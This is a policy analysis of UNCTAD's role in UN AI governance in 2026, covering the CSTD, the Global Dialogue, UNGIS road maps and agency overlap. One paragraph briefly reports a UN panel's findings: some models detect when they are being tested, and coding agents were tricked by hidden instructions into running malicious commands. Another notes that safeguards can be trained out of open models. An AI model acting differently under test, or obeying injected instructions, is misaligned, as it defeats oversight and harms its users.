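UNCTAD had its best opportunity to put its ideas to the Dialogue's organisers on 20 April 2026, eleven weeks before the Dialogue, when the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) held its session on AI. UNCTAD's staff introduced the Secretary-General's report on the subject. The Dialogue's two co-chairs then briefed the Commission, as did Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the ITU and helps coordinate the Dialogue's secretariat. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, spoke about the Panel's plans. Ministers and delegates from 12 countries, including China, Kenya and the United Kingdom, took part in the discussion. The Commission recorded who spoke but not what they said, and it sent no formal message to the Dialogue.

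*Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), the United Nations report that UNCTAD introduced, carried the Secretary-General's name, but UNCTAD's staff had drafted the issues paper it was based on. Seventeen governments and several UN agencies also contributed. The 2026 report repeatedly cites UNCTAD's 2025 report and keeps its call for connected open repositories almost word for word. It also recommends open licences for AI datasets, and provisions on data-sharing under the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

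The report left out UNCTAD's most ambitious proposals, the shared facility and the disclosure scheme, although it was UNCTAD's best opportunity to press for them. A shared facility would have directly served research, which was the report's subject. UNCTAD may have thought that governments would not agree to the proposals.

UNCTAD's work is more likely to have influenced the CSTD's resolution on science and technology. In it, the CSTD's members encouraged governments to recognise the role of "digital public infrastructure, open innovation, capacity-building and equitable international cooperation". The first three items are the headings UNCTAD had used for its proposals, in the same order. The resolution does not cite UNCTAD's report, but the match is so close that the report probably influenced it. However, the resolution does not commit anyone to anything specific, and none of the tasks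 it suggests for UNCTAD mentions AI.

Governments set UNCTAD's programme of work every four years, most recently at its sixteenth conference (UNCTAD16) in Geneva in October 2025. The Dialogue has no authority over that programme.

Rebeca Grynspan, UNCTAD's Secretary-General when the 2025 report came out, argued for the shared facility at two roundtables, according to eTrade for all, an UNCTAD-led partnership. "Maybe we cannot reproduce the infrastructure needed for AI in every country," she said, but countries could share it. At the Dialogue itself, the natural place for the idea was a session on bridging AI divides on the afternoon of 6 July, which appears in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

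### Whether the Dialogue can produce more than talk

The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) said there was an urgent need to move from declarations to "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes". Its requests for the Global Fund on AI, more cooperation among developing countries and support for open-source AI were close to UNCTAD's positions. The South Centre went further than UNCTAD by calling for governments to treat training data as a sovereign resource and for the transfer of AI technology to be mandatory. In the CSTD that April, Brazil had objected to language that made technology transfer "voluntary" and "mutually agreed", but the Commission kept "mutually agreed".

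Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, were more sympathetic in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They called the Dialogue an important attempt to bring different groups together when opportunities for international cooperation are "shrinking rapidly", though their subtitle, "What It Is and What It Could Be", suggests that they saw room for improvement.

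Egriselda López, the co-chair from El Salvador, described the Dialogue as a universal forum that should lead to tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. At an event held by the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil society groups, her Estonian colleague Rein Tammsaar said that the meeting was the second of three phases and the follow-up was the third. The event's moderator added that meetings like the Dialogue can help build shared norms while regulation catches up.

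Smaller groups do seem to find it easier to agree on specifics. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes another summit that summer, at which France brought in five partner countries. The summit's commitments included coordinated measures against AI-generated child abuse material. But most of the 118 countries are absent from this kind of meeting, so the organisers' argument for a universal forum is reasonable. It does not, however, answer the South Centre's point about money. The Global Fund was still only a proposal in July 2026, almost two years after the Advisory Body recommended it.

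The South Centre's criticism also applies to UNCTAD, whose proposals for a shared facility and a global centre would both need large, long-term contributions. UNCTAD has not said who should make them.

### How far UNCTAD covers AI safety

UNCTAD treats the risks of AI mostly as questions of fairness and market power. Its chapter on governance covers bias, privacy, deepfakes, lost jobs and the influence of large companies on regulation. Its main example of a security risk is the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty software update crashed about 8.5 million computers. The failure shows the danger of relying on a few suppliers, but it was not a failure of AI. The Secretary-General's 2026 report has one sentence on the possibility that AI could help non-experts create biological hazards.

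The Panel went much further, writing that the world lacks reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems and that some models can detect when they are being tested. It also reported that attackers could trick widely used AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read. Some of the difference is to be expected, because UNCTAD's chapter came out more than a year earlier and safety research is not UNCTAD's job.

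In a box on approaches to regulation, UNCTAD describes one strong safety idea, a "comprehensive licencing regime", as a possible solution to the weakness of voluntary principles. Companies would need licences at several stages, from buying hardware to releasing a model. This would restrict developers far more than disclosure would. UNCTAD did not include it among its main proposals.

The gap matters most for open models. UNCTAD recommends them because developing countries can use and adapt them cheaply. The Panel agreed about the benefits, and added that sensitive data can stay in the country and that the developer cannot cut off access. But it found that once a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) are released, the developer can do almost nothing to prevent misuse. Others can remove the safeguards through further training. The "trusted hubs" in UNCTAD's proposal could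 check a model before listing it, but they could not control copies that people had already downloaded.

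## How UNCTAD shares the work with the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office

UNCTAD's thin coverage of safety would matter less if other UN bodies covered it well. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office, ODET, each have a larger formal role in AI governance than UNCTAD. Their fields overlap, and in 2026 governments pressed all four bodies to coordinate better.

### What each body brings

The ITU sets technical standards, which are voluntary for countries and companies. Its members include 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. For 2026 it planned guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, according to the UN Working Group on Digital Technologies' *GDC [Global Digital Compact] Implementation Map* (2025). The ITU also organises the yearly AI for Good summit in Geneva with the Swiss government and more than 50 UN partners.

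UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, works on ethics. Its 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is not binding, but *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first widely adopted global standard on the subject. UNESCO has since added a method for judging the ethical impact of AI systems and a readiness assessment that helps governments find gaps in their institutions before relying on AI.

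ODET is part of the UN Secretariat and leads the UN's work on the Compact. It runs the online portal that tracks what UN bodies and others are doing to carry out the Compact, and it advises the UN's leaders on technology. Its main advantage is probably its closeness to the Secretary-General.

UNCTAD contributes its knowledge of trade and development, and its service to the CSTD. In ECOSOC's resolution 2026/13 of July 2026, which reviews progress on the WSIS goals, governments recognised UNESCO's policy work on AI by name. For UNCTAD, they listed its e-commerce programmes, its customs software and the *Digital Economy Report*, but did not mention AI. The paragraph on the ITU also omits AI, so the wording is little evidence of how the agencies rank, but it suggests that governments value UNCTAD mainly for digital trade.

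| Body | Contribution to AI governance | Dialogue's secretariat | UN Group on the Information Society, 2025–2026 | WSIS Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | Technical standards; AI for Good summit | Member; coordinated the first session with UNESCO | Vice-chair and permanent secretariat | Main organiser |
| UNESCO | 2021 Recommendation; readiness assessments | Member; coordinated the first session with the ITU | Vice-chair | Co-organiser |
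| ODET | Coordination of work on the Compact | Member | Participant | Not a co-organiser |
| UNCTAD | Research on trade and development; secretariat of the CSTD | None | Chair | Co-organiser |

### Who staffs the Dialogue and the Panel

The ITU names the four members of the Dialogue's joint secretariat as itself, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's own office.

UNCTAD's absence is a little odd, given what governments said they wanted. The consultations before the first Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. UNCTAD has more to offer on capacity-building than on any other part of the agenda, but it can currently only send papers and speakers.

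The Panel's staffing is less clear, because the General Assembly left it to the Secretary-General. UNCTAD has no stated role in it, but its staff could contribute informally, for example through the UN's inter-agency working group on AI, which the ITU and UNESCO lead.

### UNGIS and the joint road map

UNCTAD has a stronger position in the United Nations Group on the Information Society (UNGIS), through which UN agencies have coordinated their digital work since 2006. The chair rotates every year, and UNCTAD held it for 2025–2026. Slides by UNGIS (2026) list the ITU, UNESCO, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and ESCWA, the UN's commission for Western Asia, as vice-chairs. The group had 31 members and 20 observers in April 2026.

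UNGIS tries to fit the Compact into the older WSIS process. That process has 18 "action lines", areas of work that governments agreed in 2003, each with one or more UN agencies as facilitators. In December 2024, three months after governments adopted the Compact, UNGIS published a matrix that matched each of the Compact's commitments with existing WSIS work. In its summary of the matrix, UNGIS links AI governance to the lines on infrastructure, security, the policy environment, ethics and international cooperation, but not to line C7, which includes e-business, where UNCTAD is a facilitator.

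The General Assembly then asked UNGIS for a joint road map, which the group had only about three months to write. A small team led by the ITU, UNESCO and ESCWA developed the first ideas, according to the minutes of a one-hour online meeting on 10 February (UNGIS, 2026). ODET attended the meeting, and the whole group later had two weeks to comment on a draft. In a speech that April as the group's chair, UNCTAD credited the ITU with leading the drafting, with contributions from UNESCO, UNDP, ESCWA and UNCTAD itself (UNGIS, 2026). UNCTAD also received the road map, because UNGIS had to submit it to the CSTD.

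The result, UNGIS's *Draft Joint Implementation Road Map for WSIS–GDC Coherence* (2026), is mostly an inventory. It assigns the matrix to UNGIS, a database of WSIS projects to the ITU and the Compact's portal to ODET, and it includes a calendar up to the Compact's review in 2027. It has no budgets or targets, and UNGIS stated that each agency would continue to act within its own mandate and the decisions of its own governing body. UNGIS can therefore ask an agency to drop a duplicate project but cannot force it to.

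The ITU organises the WSIS Forum with UNESCO, UNDP and UNCTAD, as IISD reported. At this yearly conference, agencies, companies and civil society groups compare their digital projects. In 2026 it ran from 6 to 10 July, and its first two days coincided with the Dialogue. The overlap makes it easy for delegates to attend both, at least in years when the Dialogue meets in Geneva.

Governments discussed the road map at the CSTD on 21 April, and most called it a useful first step that lacked detail. Switzerland asked for timelines, clearer responsibilities and measurable outcomes, and the United Kingdom asked for an analysis of opportunities and challenges, according to the transcript in the CSTD's *Consultation on the Joint Implementation Road Map by UNGIS* (2026). The CSTD included both requests almost word for word in the draft resolution it sent to ECOSOC that week.

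ECOSOC adopted resolution 2026/13 on 21 July 2026. A United Nations transcript shows that no delegation objected or asked to speak. In paragraph 60, governments "reaffirmed" the CSTD's part in the follow-up and review of the Compact, a role that ECOSOC and the General Assembly had both already supported in 2025.

The reporting is new. UNGIS must now send the CSTD an updated road map every year, with deadlines and targets. The facilitators of the action lines must brief governments before each session, and UNCTAD, as the CSTD's secretariat, organises the briefing. UNCTAD therefore regularly sees what other agencies are doing about the Compact, but it has no authority over them.

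### One commitment followed through: digital infrastructure

In paragraph 11(c) of the Compact, governments committed to investing in resilient digital infrastructure that reaches rural and remote areas. Without it, people there could hardly use AI services, let alone build them.

Governments and companies have to do most of the building. The UN Working Group on Digital Technologies, which ODET and the ITU lead, estimates that member states and others outside the UN lead about 80 per cent of the Compact's commitments. The group's map of UN activities has 12 entries under paragraph 11(c). Five name the ITU, including entries for its conferences on radio frequencies and standards, and none names UNCTAD.

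UNCTAD appears in the next column, which lists milestones. The ITU planned to launch a "Digital Infrastructure Investment Catalyzer", a platform meant to attract investment in networks, in the third quarter of 2026. UNCTAD and UNICEF were to be co-conveners, with development banks and companies as partners. The role suits UNCTAD, which has studied foreign investment for decades.

The two coordinating groups disagree about where the commitment belongs in the WSIS process. In the road map, UNGIS matches universal connectivity with three action lines. The working group matches paragraph 11(c) with ten lines or parts of lines, including e-agriculture but not e-business. As a result, the agency responsible differs between the two documents.

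At the CSTD's session in April 2027, the facilitators are due to present a road map for each action line, with the ITU leading on infrastructure. An ITU-led task force is also due to recommend ways to finance digital development in poorer countries, as the G77 group of developing countries requested. UNCTAD will prepare and run the session, where governments will examine the road maps and the recommendations. The ITU does most of the technical work on this commitment, while UNCTAD also helps to find investors.

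Responsibility is much clearer for data governance. Under paragraph 48, the ITU lists only the CSTD and one UN University project on social security. Governments had named the CSTD in the Compact, so the agencies had little to decide among themselves.

### One lead office or several mandates

The agencies' work overlaps. A developing country can ask UNESCO to assess its readiness for AI, UNDP its digital readiness, and UNCTAD its readiness for e-commerce. These assessments cover different things, but in a small ministry the same few officials may have to answer all three sets of questions.

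Attempts to coordinate have added paperwork. By April 2027 the UN will have produced a matrix, an implementation map, a joint road map and a road map for each action line, all linking the Compact to the same WSIS process.

A single lead office would give governments one place to ask who is doing what, and one office to hold responsible when work is neglected. It would also help small delegations, which cannot follow several processes in two cities. The Advisory Body proposed an AI office in the UN Secretariat to address this kind of problem, and ODET is the closest the UN has to such an office.

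The ITU and UNESCO have their own treaties, member states and budgets, and the Secretary-General cannot give them orders. Expertise is another reason to keep several mandates, because an office of generalists in New York could not easily replace the ITU's engineers or UNCTAD's trade economists. UNGIS makes a similar case for itself. CADE's *The United Nations Group on the Information Society urges stronger system-wide coordination* summarises its argument that the UN should bring two decades of WSIS experience to the Compact.

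Speakers in the April transcript disagreed about whether the Compact should fit inside the WSIS process or stand beside it, though none asked for one office to take over. In 2025, ECOSOC had recommended that UNGIS "integrate" the Compact's commitments into the WSIS architecture. The General Assembly softened this in December 2025 to a call for more "coherence" between the two. The European Union still wanted the Compact "firmly anchored" in WSIS, without new entities. Portugal objected that the draft road map gave parts of the WSIS process a more central place than governments had agreed.

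ODET supported the road map but wanted it to look beyond WSIS, for example to the UN's science and technology forum and to human rights bodies. It also pointed out that UNGIS had put the 2026 Dialogue in Geneva on the calendar but not the 2027 one in New York. The omission may have been an oversight, but it fits Portugal's complaint, since the ITU, UNESCO and UNCTAD all gain when governments treat WSIS as the main framework, while ODET gains when they choose the Compact.

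Switzerland and Austria wanted UNGIS and the UN Working Group on Digital Technologies to cooperate more closely. Merging the two would be a more realistic reform than creating a single office, because it would not change any agency's mandate. The ITU, UNESCO and ESCWA already help lead both groups. UNCTAD and UNDP have leading posts only in UNGIS, and ODET only in the working group. UNCTAD could therefore lose its leading post in a merger.

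### What could change UNCTAD's part

The General Assembly's coming review of the Compact could be narrow or wide. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, argues that a narrow review would only check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs. A wide one would also assess arrangements outside the UN, such as the OECD's AI principles and the China-led World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in July 2026. Schoemaker, who works for the UN University, prefers a wide review because it would let countries that belong to none of these arrangements express their views. Co-facilitators appointed by the President of the Assembly will largely decide the scope.

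A narrow review would suit UNCTAD fairly well, because paragraph 48 would be one of only a few items and the CSTD's work would be easy to see. The CSTD's chair told ECOSOC that the commission would review the Working Group's progress report at its 19 to 23 April 2027 session and then send it to the Assembly. In a wide review, much larger subjects could draw attention away from that report. But Schoemaker also wants the UN to assess the quality and origin of the data that goes into AI, and names the Working Group as one of three initiatives that already touch on this. If governments agreed, UNCTAD could have more work.

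Money is a more immediate problem. UNCTAD's core funding comes from the UN's regular budget, while the ITU and UNESCO have their own budgets, so cuts at UN headquarters affect UNCTAD directly. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that US funding cuts have hit the UN hard. Secretary-General António Guterres began the UN80 reform programme in 2025 to reduce costs and overlap, and Switzerland cited it at the CSTD as a reason to avoid duplicated digital work. UNCTAD's service to the CSTD is probably safer than its digital training and advice, because other agencies offer similar help but none serves the commission.

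President Donald Trump also ordered US agencies to withdraw from UNCTAD itself, one of 66 international organisations listed in a memorandum of 7 January 2026. For UN bodies, this meant ending participation and funding as far as the law allows. The United States has nonetheless stayed in the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which UNCTAD serves. The commission recorded that the US representative explained the country's position on draft resolutions in April 2026, so UNCTAD could lose US funding and still have to accommodate US objections.

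UNCTAD's leadership is unsettled too. Its head, Rebeca Grynspan, is a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN Secretary-General when his term ends on 31 December 2026. She is on leave to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 UN Secretary-General Candidate Series* (2026). In the Security Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November, Grynspan came first with 11 votes in favour and 4 against, but two of the votes against came from permanent members, which can veto a candidate. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had 8 in favour and 5 against, with only one of the five from a permanent member. By 4 December, the Council had not agreed on a candidate.

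The Secretary-General has more influence over the UN's AI work than the head of UNCTAD. ODET reports to the Secretary-General, who also recommends the Panel's members and whose office helps run the Dialogue. If Grynspan won, the Secretary-General would be a supporter of shared AI infrastructure. UNCTAD would need a new head, and it would not automatically gain new tasks, because governments decide those.
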